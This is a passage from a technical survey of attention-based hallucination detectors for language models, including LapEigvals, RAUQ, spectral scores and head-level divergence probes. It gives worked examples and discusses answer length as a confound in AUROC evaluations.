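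Binkowski and colleagues then asked whether the selected sinks have much effect on the model's computation. They compared the length of the attention output vectors in hallucinated and correct answers, at the tokens the probe treated as important. In Llama-3.2-3B, both the difference in length and the probe's weights peaked in the middle layers on GSM8K and NQ-Open. They conclude that the probe mainly relies on computationally active sinks, their term for sinks with long value vectors.

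The evidence for this is indirect. The length of an output vector depends on the attention shares as well as the value vectors, and in some layers the two curves diverged. Binkowski and colleagues caution that sink scores correlate with hallucinations, but that their results do not show that sinks cause them. They suggest testing for a causal link by disabling heads or otherwise changing how sinks form, and checking whether the model hallucinates less.

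A probe can use both heads whose sinks are stronger in hallucinated answers and heads whose sinks are weaker, so its success does not mean that hallucinated answers have stronger sinks overall. The 2026 paper describes hallucination as a shift from attention spread over the input to attention collapsed onto a few tokens. That is one interpretation of the results, but a probe could do equally well if sinks became weaker in many heads.

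### More elaborate spectra

A matrix's spectrum is the set of its eigenvalues. Two later methods, from 2026, extract more from the spectrum than a list of large eigenvalues. They add new ways to interpret attention and new scores that need no trained probe, but they have not clearly improved on LapEigvals as a trained detector.

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, introduces Free-Energy Signatures. The method averages the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, and also averages the attention between each pair of tokens over both directions. The resulting Laplacian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are no longer the diagonal entries and take real work to compute. The method then treats them like the energy levels of a physical system and computes sums such as

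Z(β) = exp(−βλ₁) + exp(−βλ₂) + … + exp(−βλₙ)

β determines how much each eigenvalue contributes to the sum. For eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 3, the sum is 2.65 at β = 0.1, where all three contribute, and 1.01 at β = 5, where almost all of it comes from the zero. Khazem computes three quantities based on this sum at 20 values of β, plus 30 numbers that describe the spacing of the eigenvalues. A logistic regression uses the resulting 90 numbers per layer.

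Free-Energy Signatures had a mean AUROC of 0.763 over six models and six data sets, compared with 0.698 for Khazem's version of LapEigvals. That version used ten eigenvalues per layer, whereas the original used up to 100 per head, so the comparison does not show that Free-Energy Signatures beat LapEigvals as published. A baseline using four graph measures from *Geometry of Reason*, a method for checking mathematical reasoning, scored 0.739. Which of those measures works best depends on the model. In *Geometry of Reason*, a different measure worked best for a model with sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text.

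Some of Khazem's numbers are also hard to reconcile. The full set of features has a mean AUROC of 0.763 in the main comparison but 0.798 in the ablations, on what Khazem describes as the same 36 combinations. A probe trained on Llama-3-8B and applied to five other models averaged 0.84 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Probes trained and tested on the same model averaged only 0.68 there, even though transfer normally lowers a probe's performance.

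Free-Energy Signatures also include a score that needs no probe. It is based on the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues, which tend to stay apart in a large random matrix whose entries are well mixed but often fall close together if they are independent. A standard measure of spacing averages about 0.54 for well-mixed matrices and 0.39 for independent eigenvalues. On HaluEval, Khazem found an average of 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones. The score, which measures the departure from well-mixed spacing, had a mean AUROC of 0.71. On the two math data sets, however, its polarity reversed, so a user still needs a few labelled answers for each kind of task.

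The second method uses what Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, call the token-difference operator. It measures how much of the difference between tokens survives one attention step. Suppose each token has a number, and a head replaces it with a weighted average of the numbers the token can attend to. All the differences survive if every token attends only to itself, and none survive if every token attends only to token 1, because the outputs are then all equal.

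The plain matrix AᵀA, whose eigenvalues are a common way to measure how strongly a matrix acts, handles the second case badly. Its largest eigenvalue equals the number of tokens, so the head appears to transmit more and more as the text grows. Viganò and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the attention that each token receives. With C as the diagonal matrix of column totals, their operator is

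D = C⁻¹AᵀA

Its largest eigenvalue is always 1 and corresponds to all tokens carrying the same number. The other eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much of the differences between tokens remains. In the four-token examples, they add up to 0.09 for the first-token matrix, which makes nearly all outputs alike, 0.62 for the uniform matrix, and 1.33 for the window matrix, which keeps the outputs most distinct. The maximum possible sum is 3.

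Viganò and colleagues compared several such measures across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the older measures varied closely with the head's sink score, while the new one was much less closely related to it. The entropy of the Laplacian's diagonal, which describes how evenly the values used by LapEigvals are distributed, was the least related to sinks. This complicates the claim that LapEigvals works because of sinks but does not refute it, because LapEigvals uses the largest values and not their entropy.

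They also trained probes on the 16 largest eigenvalues of their operator, following the LapEigvals protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, with a DeepSeek model as the judge.

| Data set | Self-attention | LapEigvals | Token-difference spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.778 | 0.852 | 0.824 |
| GSM8K | 0.859 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.873 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.836 | 0.810 | 0.845 |

Each spectrum scores higher on two data sets, but the new one leads by only 0.0003 on GSM8K. Viganò and colleagues acknowledge that Laplacian features can match or surpass theirs, especially since Laplacian features take much less computation, so a probe can use more of them.

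The new spectrum was more useful in a score that needs no trained probe. At each token, the score combines the token's probability with the model's confidence so far, which it reduces more when the spectrum shows that few independent differences between tokens survive. Viganò and colleagues measured how well the score identifies the answers to reject, where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than random. On summaries by Llama-3.1-8B it reached 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the same formula with a Laplacian measure. On question answering the figures were 0.38 and 0.33. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score reached 0.36 on summaries, slightly below the 0.38 reached by the average entropy of the model's predictions, which requires no attention matrices.

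## Head-by-head measures of how widely attention is spread

LapEigvals and SinkProbe summarise the attention that tokens receive. Measuring how evenly attention is spread across each row of a head's attention matrix tests more directly whether hallucinated answers have concentrated or diffuse attention. Van Dijk does this with one number per head. Ogasa and Arase combine a row measure with two column measures. A third method, RAUQ, uses only the attention each token gives to the token just before it.

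### Distance from uniform attention

Van Dijk compares every row with one that spreads attention equally over all T visible tokens. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With a uniform reference it simplifies to

divergence = ln T − H

where H is the entropy of the row. The divergence is 0 for uniform attention and ln T when all the attention goes to one token. These are the values for the last rows of the three four-token matrices:

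| Matrix | Last row | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| First-token | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Window | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first-token and window rows score almost the same, although the first concentrates attention on a fixed token and the second on the nearest neighbours. Entropy does not depend on the order of the entries, so a row that put 0.85 on the right date in a source text would also score 0.80.

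The term ln T makes the divergence grow with the length of the text. A head that always splits its attention equally between two tokens has a divergence of 0.69 when 4 tokens are visible, 3.91 when 100 are, and 6.21 when 1,000 are. Ogasa and Arase's row measure divides the entropy by its largest possible value, but it still depends on length, falling from 0.50 to 0.15 to 0.10 for the same head. By both measures, the head seems to become more concentrated as the text grows, even though it still splits its attention equally between two tokens.

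### Van Dijk's probe

Van Dijk had three models generate answers live, always picking the most likely next token. The method averages each head's divergence over the answer's tokens. A logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero, then predicts from these averages whether the answer is correct. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so its regression starts from 672 averages per answer. The table gives AUROC on held-out answers.

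| Data set | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical to every reported digit, including the accuracy and the standard deviations. One row may be an accidental copy of the other.

The TruthfulQA results are the highest, but they come from an easier and smaller test. The models saw a list of options in random order and had to reply with a single letter, so the probe had little more than one row of attention per head. Van Dijk marked replies without a letter as incorrect, and a probe might recognise such replies by their form. Questions with more options have longer prompts, which raises ln T, and guesses on them are less likely to be right. Each random sample contained only 272 questions,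 fewer than half the number of heads in Llama-3.2-3B.

Van Dijk compares the 0.91 for Llama-3.2-3B with the 0.83 that LapEigvals reached on TruthfulQA with the same model, but LapEigvals classified free-text answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. On TriviaQA, where both studies used free-text answers, the two methods scored almost the same, 0.835 and 0.836.

Qwen3-4B's 0.95 on GSM8K should also be read with caution. The models could write at most 256 tokens per math problem, and a solution that stops before the final number will usually count as wrong. If Qwen often hit the limit, the probe could have learned to recognise unfinished solutions.

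### Removing heads and checking length

To locate the signal, van Dijk removed parts of the input and retrained the probe for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA. The AUROC with all heads was 0.858 in this experiment.

| Change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Without the 5 heads with the largest weights | 0.857 |
| Without the top 10 | 0.853 |
| Without the top 20 | 0.862 |
| Without the top 50 | 0.872 |
| Without the early layers | 0.849 |
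| Without the middle layers | 0.844 |
| Without the late layers | 0.862 |
| Highest value per head instead of the average | 0.795 |

Removing the 50 heads most important to the probe raised its AUROC by 0.014, so many heads must carry overlapping information. Van Dijk also concludes that the middle layers matter most, but the evidence is thin, since removing them lowered AUROC by the same amount. In Llama, 54% of the heads that the probes selected were in the middle third of the layers, but in Qwen the middle and last thirds each had 36%. No head was selected on all four data sets.

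Van Dijk tested simple properties of the text as rival explanations and describes the results as close to chance or weakly reversed. Longer answers were more often wrong, so answer length had an AUROC of 0.36 for identifying correct answers, or 0.64 for identifying wrong ones. Prompt length was a weaker signal, at 0.44 and 0.56. A trained probe can easily use a reversed signal. Length alone cannot produce an AUROC of 0.84, but these tests do not show how well divergence would separate right from wrong answers of equal length.

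### Concentration and diffusion in the same answers

Van Dijk offers two explanations for why the measure works. In one, a model that lacks knowledge fails to single out the relevant tokens, so its attention is diffuse and wrong answers should have low divergence. In the other, a hallucinating model is wrongly confident and concentrates its attention on a few misleading tokens, so wrong answers should have high divergence.

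The experiments don't settle the choice between them. The average worked much better than the highest value per head, and van Dijk takes this as evidence of consistent diffusion rather than isolated spikes. But in a separate analysis of the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, divergence was higher in wrong answers and the gap was widest at the 99th, so the most extreme concentration was associated with error.

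Both patterns can occur in one answer. Suppose the four tokens of a correct answer each have a divergence of 2.5, while those of a wrong answer have 1, 1, 1 and 5. The wrong answer has the lower average, 2, and the higher maximum, 5. A rule that flags diffuse attention could therefore catch the wrong answer using the average, and a rule that flags concentrated attention could catch it using the maximum.

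Answer length may also contribute to the extreme values. After a prompt of 40 tokens, the largest possible divergence is 3.7 at the first answer token and 4.3 at the 32nd, the last that van Dijk allowed on TriviaQA. Longer answers can therefore reach higher values, and the wrong answers tended to be longer.

Van Dijk also reports that the signal peaks at names and numbers, where factual errors would be. About 73% of the words in the top 1% of divergence were named entities. However, the sample had 1,445 words, so the top 1% is about 15 words, 11 of them named entities. Named entities made up 67% of the whole sample, so about 10 of the 15 would be expected by chance.

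In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) used forced scoring on pairs of true and false answers to test a simpler measure, the entropy of the last answer token's attention row, averaged over the heads of one layer. On HaluEval's question-answering part, with the supporting passage in the prompt, false answers had more diffuse attention, and the first layer gave an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.90 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B. On TruthfulQA, which has no source text, the best of three layers reached only 0.49 to 0.60.

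Aiersilan's explanation is that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. This is doubtful for the first layer, which computes its queries and keys before any information has moved between tokens. It can match a name in the answer to the same name in the passage, but it cannot use what the passage says about that name. The score also depends heavily on which token comes last. If false answers more often end in a full stop, while true ones are bare names, the entropy could separate them for that reason alone. Dahlem and colleagues found almost no difference in mean entropy on HaluEval, so the result probably depends on the choice of layer and token.

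### Attention given and received

Ogasa and Arase try to find the hallucinated words within an answer, so they need a label for every token. They describe each token with three numbers per head. Two are the average attention the token receives and the entropy of the attention it gives, both defined earlier. The third, incoming entropy, measures whether the attention a token receives comes from many later tokens or only a few. Its normalised value is 1 if ten tokens attend to the token equally and 0 if only one attends to it.

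They expected a hallucinated phrase to form a group whose tokens attend to each other while the rest of the answer ignores them. Average attention received would then be low, and the two entropies would reveal the narrow group. (The printed formula for incoming entropy divides by row totals where column totals would be needed, so the computed values may not behave exactly as described.)

The method uses only the part of the attention matrix in which answer tokens attend to answer tokens. Each row of this part usually sums to less than 1, because the rest of the attention goes to the prompt. The formula doesn't rescale the rows, so the entropy of attention given also reflects how much a head attends to the source. For example, the normalised entropy is 1 when two answer tokens each receive a 0.5 share of the attention, but 0.43 when each receives 0.05, although the attention is divided just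 as evenly between them.

With Llama-3-8B as the reader, each token has 3,072 features. A small transformer followed by a conditional random field classifies the tokens. The conditional random field takes neighbouring labels into account and so favours unbroken passages. The training and test answers are RAGTruth responses by other models. The table gives F1 for hallucinated tokens, which make up 3% to 5% of all tokens.

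| Method | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, all three features | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B, average received only | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to mark errors | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all three features | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to mark errors | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The average attention received accounts for nearly all of the performance, and the two entropies add only 0.01 to 0.02. Multiplying each share of attention by the length of the vector it carries raised F1 on summaries from 0.43 to 0.45 but didn't help on the other tasks. On data-to-text, the classifier's advantage over fine-tuning almost disappears with Qwen. Ogasa and Arase also searched through up to 200 settings for their classifier but list only one for fine-tuning.

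Lookback Lens did far worse in this comparison, with an F1 of 0.21 on question answering and nearly 0 on the other tasks. It labelled almost every token as supported. F1 depends on a threshold, so this result does not mean lookback ratios rank the tokens badly.

Results varied by type of error and by task. In question answering, the method found 74% of the tokens in plainly baseless additions but only 4% of those in plain contradictions of the source, while the fine-tuned model found 8% of the tokens in contradictions. In data-to-text, the attention features found 65% of the tokens in contradictions, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned model. The most likely reason for the reversal is the training data, since contradictions make up about half of the hallucinated tokens in the data-to-text test set but only 8% in question answering. The classifier seems to learn the attention pattern that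 goes with each task's common errors, which is hard to reconcile with a single pattern for all hallucinations.

### RAUQ and the previous token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, look at only one entry per row, the attention to the preceding token. In their main example, they ask Llama-3.1-8B what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The model's answer includes a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In the 29th layer, most heads put little attention on the preceding token anywhere in the answer. One head puts a lot there, except at "falcon", where the amount drops sharply.

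Averaging over all heads hides such a drop. Suppose one of 32 heads goes from 0.6 to 0.2 while the others stay at 0.05. The layer's average only falls from 0.067 to 0.055, and small random changes in the other 31 heads can easily mask that. Vazhentsev and colleagues found the same effect in TruthfulQA answers, where a single well-chosen head clearly separated correct from incorrect answers but the layer average largely obscured the difference. Attention to tokens more than two positions back hardly differed between correct and incorrect answers.

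The RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) method finds suitable heads without labels. In each layer, it picks the head with the highest attention to the previous token, averaged over the answer. On a translation data set, it picked the same head for more than 80% of the inputs in 11 of the 13 layers used. The choice was less stable on CoQA, where it did so in 5 layers. Using 100 labelled examples to select the best fixed head for each layer brought no improvement.

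These heads were selected because they concentrate on the nearest neighbours, so a drop in that attention means it has moved elsewhere. It could have moved to an attention sink, a relevant word in the prompt, or a hundred tokens at once. RAUQ treats these cases alike, so it can't distinguish over-concentrated from over-diffuse attention.

The method combines this attention with the model's own probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to token i, and aᵢ the attention to the previous token in the selected head. The confidence in each token is

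c₁ = p₁

cᵢ = α·pᵢ + (1 − α)·aᵢ·cᵢ₋₁

The second term carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens, since a model may assign high probability to a token that continues an earlier mistake. RAUQ averages −ln cᵢ over the answer and takes the highest average among the middle third of the layers. The weight α is 0.2 for base models and 0.9 for instruction-tuned models, for which a measure based on the entropy of the predictions also replaces pᵢ.

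For example, three tokens might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, with attention of 0.7 at both the second and the third. With α = 0.2, their confidences are 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the layer's score is 0.37. If attention at the second token drops to 0.1, the confidences become 0.90, 0.23 and 0.31, with the third falling because the second does. The score rises to 0.91, although the probabilities are unchanged.

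The paper describes aᵢ both as attention from token i to token i − 1 and as attention to token i − 1 while the model generates token i. These are different entries of the attention matrix. The model generates token i from position i − 1, so the second entry is in row i − 1 and is token i − 1's attention to itself, which is the quantity LLM-Check uses.

### How much the attention contributes

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ in live generation on seven question-answering sets, three summarisation sets and two translation sets. Many of these tasks have no clear line between right and wrong, so the main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It measures how much rejecting the most uncertain answers, up to half of the total, improves the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0 is equivalent to random rejection. The table gives averages over the twelve data sets.

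| Model | RAUQ | Perplexity | Probability of whole answer | LLM-Check's attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Perplexity is the right baseline because RAUQ with α = 1 is equivalent to it. Using attention and recurrence together improves on perplexity by 0.004 to 0.043. Average AUROC, which requires a cut-off between good and bad answers, is 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity.

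The largest gains were in translation. On TruthfulQA, the source of the falcon example, perplexity did better than RAUQ for three of the four models. Vazhentsev and colleagues also inspected Llama-3.1-8B's 20 most uncertain and 20 least uncertain answers on TruthfulQA. They found that 95% of the most uncertain answers were wrong, but so were half of the least uncertain, mostly because they repeated common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception can generate it with high probability and ordinary attention.

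A further experiment added parts of RAUQ to LLM-Check's attention score. Leaving out the prompt tokens raised the average for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.07 to 0.10, and selecting heads raised it to 0.14. Attention alone is still far below the 0.37 that perplexity reaches, so most of RAUQ's performance comes from the token probabilities.

The full formula scored 0.41, compared with 0.39 without recurrence and 0.33 without attention. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried measuring the drop by subtracting a head's recent average from its current attention, which lowered the score to 0.37. Much of that loss comes from the CNN/DailyMail summaries, where RAUQ's results are unstable. With the same model, RAUQ scores 0.45 on them in the main results but 0.16 and 0.19 in two other comparisons.

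Viganò and colleagues provide some evidence that attention can contain information that the probabilities lack. They asked a model to copy a string of 0s, or the same string with a single 1 in it. As the strings got longer, perplexity became almost the same for both, but RAUQ still differed. They also found that attention to the previous token identifies heads that shift information by one position, but misses heads that copy it from further back. Their own score, which uses the token-difference spectrum, did better than RAUQ on summaries with Qwen2.5-7B (0.36 against 0.33) and worse on question answering (0.37 against 0.39).

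RAUQ adds very little computing time. Llama-3.1-8B took an average of 1.16 seconds to generate an answer, 1.17 seconds with RAUQ and 6.4 seconds with semantic entropy. This comparison applies only when the software makes the attention weights available, and many fast implementations never store them.

The method also assumes that a model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models can fill in tokens in a different order, so the token to the left may not be the most recently written one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an average rejection ratio of −0.01 for RAUQ on one such model, ReFusion. Perplexity scored −0.05 on the same model, so the failure is not specific to attention-based methods.

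RAUQ averages over tokens but still favours short answers. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 1 and the selected head always puts 0.7 on the previous token. With α = 0.2, the confidence starts at 1 and falls towards 0.45, because each step multiplies the earlier confidence by 0.7. A two-token answer then has an uncertainty of 0.14 and a ten-token answer 0.58, although they differ only in length.

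## Answer length as a rival explanation

Suppose the hallucinated answers in a test average 15 tokens and the correct ones 5. Any score that rises or falls with text length will separate the two groups, even if it is unrelated to truth. Counting tokens would work just as well, without access to the model. Many attention scores change with length, so a high AUROC is evidence about attention only if length alone could not have produced it.

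### Length in the three benchmarks

Dahlem and colleagues measured the correlation between answer length and the hallucination label in their three benchmarks. A positive correlation means hallucinated answers tend to be longer. They also tested length alone as a detector on 300 answers from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correlation of length with hallucination | AUROC of length alone |
|---|---|---|
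| HaluEval | +0.70 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.13 | 0.56 |

On HaluEval, counting tokens identifies the false answers almost perfectly. ChatGPT could make them about five words longer than the true ones, which is a large difference when the median answer has only seven tokens.

False answers in MedHallu tend to be shorter, so a score that depends only on length will have opposite polarities on HaluEval and MedHallu. A reversal is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the two benchmarks contain different kinds of attention failure.

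The 0.74 for MedHallu is surprisingly high, because Pandit and colleagues required each false answer to be within 10% of the true answer's length. If true answers ranged evenly from 20 to 60 tokens and every false answer were exactly 10% shorter, length alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.60. Perhaps the 10% limit applied to something other than tokens, or some answers broke it. The two negative correlations are also uncertain, because their reported significance levels imply samples of only about 100 and 200 answers.

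### How length enters an attention score

The effect of length is clearest in the uniform matrix, where token i divides its attention equally among i tokens, so its attention to itself is 1/i. LLM-Check's attention score averages the logarithms of these self-attention values, and LapEigvals subtracts each token's self-attention from the average attention it receives. The table shows how both change as the text grows.

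| Tokens in the text | Last token's self-attention | LLM-Check's score | First token's eigenvalue in LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.79 | −0.48 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −1.51 | −0.71 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −3.64 | −0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −5.91 | −0.99 |

The head follows the same rule at every length, but both numbers fall as the answer gets longer. LLM-Check's score falls even though the method divides by the number of tokens, because each new term is lower than the average of the earlier ones.

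By contrast, if a head always splits its attention equally between a token and the one before it, LLM-Check's score soon settles near −0.69, however long the text becomes. A probe that receives scores from hundreds of heads with different sensitivities to length can combine them to estimate length without being given the token count.

A long prompt weakens the effect but does not remove it. With a uniform head and a prompt of 100 tokens, LLM-Check's score is −3.68 after a 5-token answer and −3.77 after a 15-token answer. This small difference would separate the two groups perfectly if every prompt had 100 tokens, but real prompts vary in length, which obscures the difference.

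Dahlem and colleagues also object that the sum of the degrees in LapEigvals grows with the length of the text. This is true of plain column totals, which sum to the number of tokens, but LapEigvals uses averages. In the uniform matrix, the averages sum to 1.42 for 4 tokens and only 1.63 for 100. The individual values still change with length, as the table shows, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

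Dividing a feature by a power of the answer length does not reliably remove its correlation with length. In GPT-2, one eigenvalue-based feature had a correlation of 0.78 with length, and dividing it by the square root of the length changed the correlation to −0.61.

Answer length has much less effect on the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, because averaging over 100 tokens gives about the same expected value as averaging over 10, with less noise. When Dahlem and colleagues controlled for length, the AUROC of this output entropy changed by about 0.01, while that of LLM-Check's hidden score fell by about 0.09. The highest entropy in an answer, however, tends to rise with length, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an extreme value.

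### A bias shared by score and label

In live generation, the labels themselves may depend on answer length. ROUGE-L, a common automatic labelling method, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words in that sequence with the share of the reference's words in it.

For example, suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813". A model replies in 12 words that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. Only "1813" matches the reference, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and the F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15. This is below a common threshold of 0.3, so ROUGE-L labels the correct answer a hallucination. At that threshold, with a one-word reference, ROUGE-L mislabels every correct answer of six words or more.

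Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what such errors do to AUROC. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score, the result can be written as

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

where p is the share of "correct" labels that are right and q is the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right. With p and q both at 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.8 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.7 appears to have 0.66. Both look worse than they are, but the better detector still ranks first.

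This protection disappears when the score and the labelling errors both depend on length. If a detector gives long answers high hallucination scores and ROUGE-L wrongly labels long correct answers as hallucinations, the labelling errors inflate the detector's measured performance. A detector that ignores length gets no such boost and can rank lower, even if it is better at finding real errors. Santilli and colleagues prove that the distortion depends on the detector, so collecting more answers cannot remove it.

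They then tested eight uncertainty scores with seven ways of labelling answers. Four models with about 7 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, each in one brief but complete sentence. Changing only the labelling method changed how the detectors ranked. Counts of tokens or characters were competitive when labels came from word overlap or from similarity between text embeddings, but they ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

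Four people also rated each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The language-model judges agreed most closely with these ratings, and the judges' verdicts did not visibly depend on answer length. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend such judges if researchers check them against human labels on each new task.

None of the eight scores used attention matrices, but the argument applies to any score. The TOHA experiments on CoQA and SQuAD are an obvious candidate for this bias because their exact-match rule excluded long correct answers. Forced scoring on a benchmark avoids the problem of automatic labelling, but the way the benchmark was built can still make true and false answers differ in length.

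### Token counts against elaborate detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well answer length detects hallucinations. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. For each question, the models wrote one answer at a low temperature and ten more at a temperature of 1 for detectors that compare several answers. The study labelled the low-temperature answers in two ways, using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

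The table gives the mean AUROC over the three data sets when the prompt contained no worked examples. EigenScore is the score that INSIDE uses.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
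| LLM-Check's hidden score | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length outperforms every other detector in the table. With the judge's labels, its performance drops sharply and semantic entropy is clearly better, but length still outperforms LLM-Check's hidden score on both models and perplexity on Mistral.

ROUGE-L labels were particularly poor for Mistral. On NQ-Open without worked examples, its accuracy was 7.8% by ROUGE-L and 39.0% by the judge. Adding five examples of short answers to the prompt made the model's answers more like the references, so the two figures moved closer, to 20.9% and 35.8%.

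Three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, in a sample that deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with them was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. Both methods caught 96% of the hallucinations, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L called hallucinated really were, compared with 74% for the judge. The selection of disagreements makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on a random sample. (The discussion of this result in the paper credits ROUGE-L with high precision, which its own figures contradict.)

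A further experiment repeated sentences within Mistral's answers. On NQ-Open with ROUGE-L labels, a detector's AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 after one repetition and to 0.96 after four. The repetition did not change the facts in the answers, so this gain cannot reflect better detection of errors.

Janiak and colleagues also found that several detectors' scores correlate strongly with length, including EigenScore, at 0.83 and 0.89 on the two models. Perplexity's correlation with length was 0.84 on Llama and −0.42 on Mistral, although its formula averages over tokens, as mean output entropy does. A score with no length effect built into its formula can therefore still correlate strongly with length, for instance if a model's later tokens are systematically easier or harder to predict than its first ones.

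Some of the association between length and error in live generation may be real. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds explanation to make a wrong answer coherent, or that one error leads to others. Length would then be a useful warning sign, and an attention-based detector would have to improve on length to justify reading the matrices.

### What length could explain in the attention studies

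Janiak and colleagues did not test any attention-based detector, but their setup is close to the one Binkowski and colleagues used to test self-attention scores. Both groups used Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.1 and asked for the briefest possible answers. The next table compares answer length alone with the untrained self-attention score from the 2026 study and the probe on self-attention values from the 2025 study. The length results are for prompts with five worked examples and use the judge's labels.

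| Data set | Length alone | Untrained self-attention | Self-attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SQuAD | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The untrained score does about as well as counting tokens, so length could account for much of its success. The probe does better, especially on TriviaQA, so it must use something besides length. The comparison is only approximate because the attention studies removed refusals, while Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. If these refusals were full sentences and correct answers were a few words, including them would make length look more useful than it is on actual answers.

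The main AUROCs for LLM-Check, Lookback Lens, LapEigvals, SinkProbe and TOHA compare hallucinated and correct answers of any length. These methods average over tokens in different ways, but averaging does not show whether length explains the result. In their work on translation, Guerreiro and colleagues compared each translation with good ones of similar length, which adjusts the score itself for length. Van Dijk reported how well length alone predicts errors, but not how well attention separates answers of equal length. Dahlem and colleagues used the latter as their main measure.

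### Length-controlled AUROC

To compute length-controlled AUROC, Dahlem and colleagues count the tokens in each answer, excluding the prompt, and sort the answers by length into bins that hold about the same number of answers. Within each bin, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, replace each score with its residual (the amount by which it lies above or below the line), and calculate an AUROC from the residuals. They then average the AUROCs across bins, weighting each bin by its number of pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer.

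Here is a small example with eight answers in two bins.

| Bin | Length | Label | Score | Value on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | Correct | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Short | 4 | Correct | 14 | 12 | +2 |
| Short | 6 | Correct | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| Short | 6 | Hallucinated | 22 | 21 | +1 |
| Long | 10 | Correct | 33 | 32 | +1 |
| Long | 10 | Hallucinated | 31 | 32 | −1 |
| Long | 12 | Hallucinated | 40 | 42 | −2 |
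| Long | 12 | Hallucinated | 44 | 42 | +2 |

Without controlling for length, the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.88. Comparing only answers in the same bin leaves six pairs, and the hallucinated answer has the higher score in five of them, an AUROC of 0.83. When residuals replace the scores, the hallucinated answer has the higher residual in two of three pairs in the short bin and one of three in the long bin. Both bins have three pairs, so they count equally, and the length-controlled AUROC is 3/6, or 0.5. In this example, the score contained no information beyond length.

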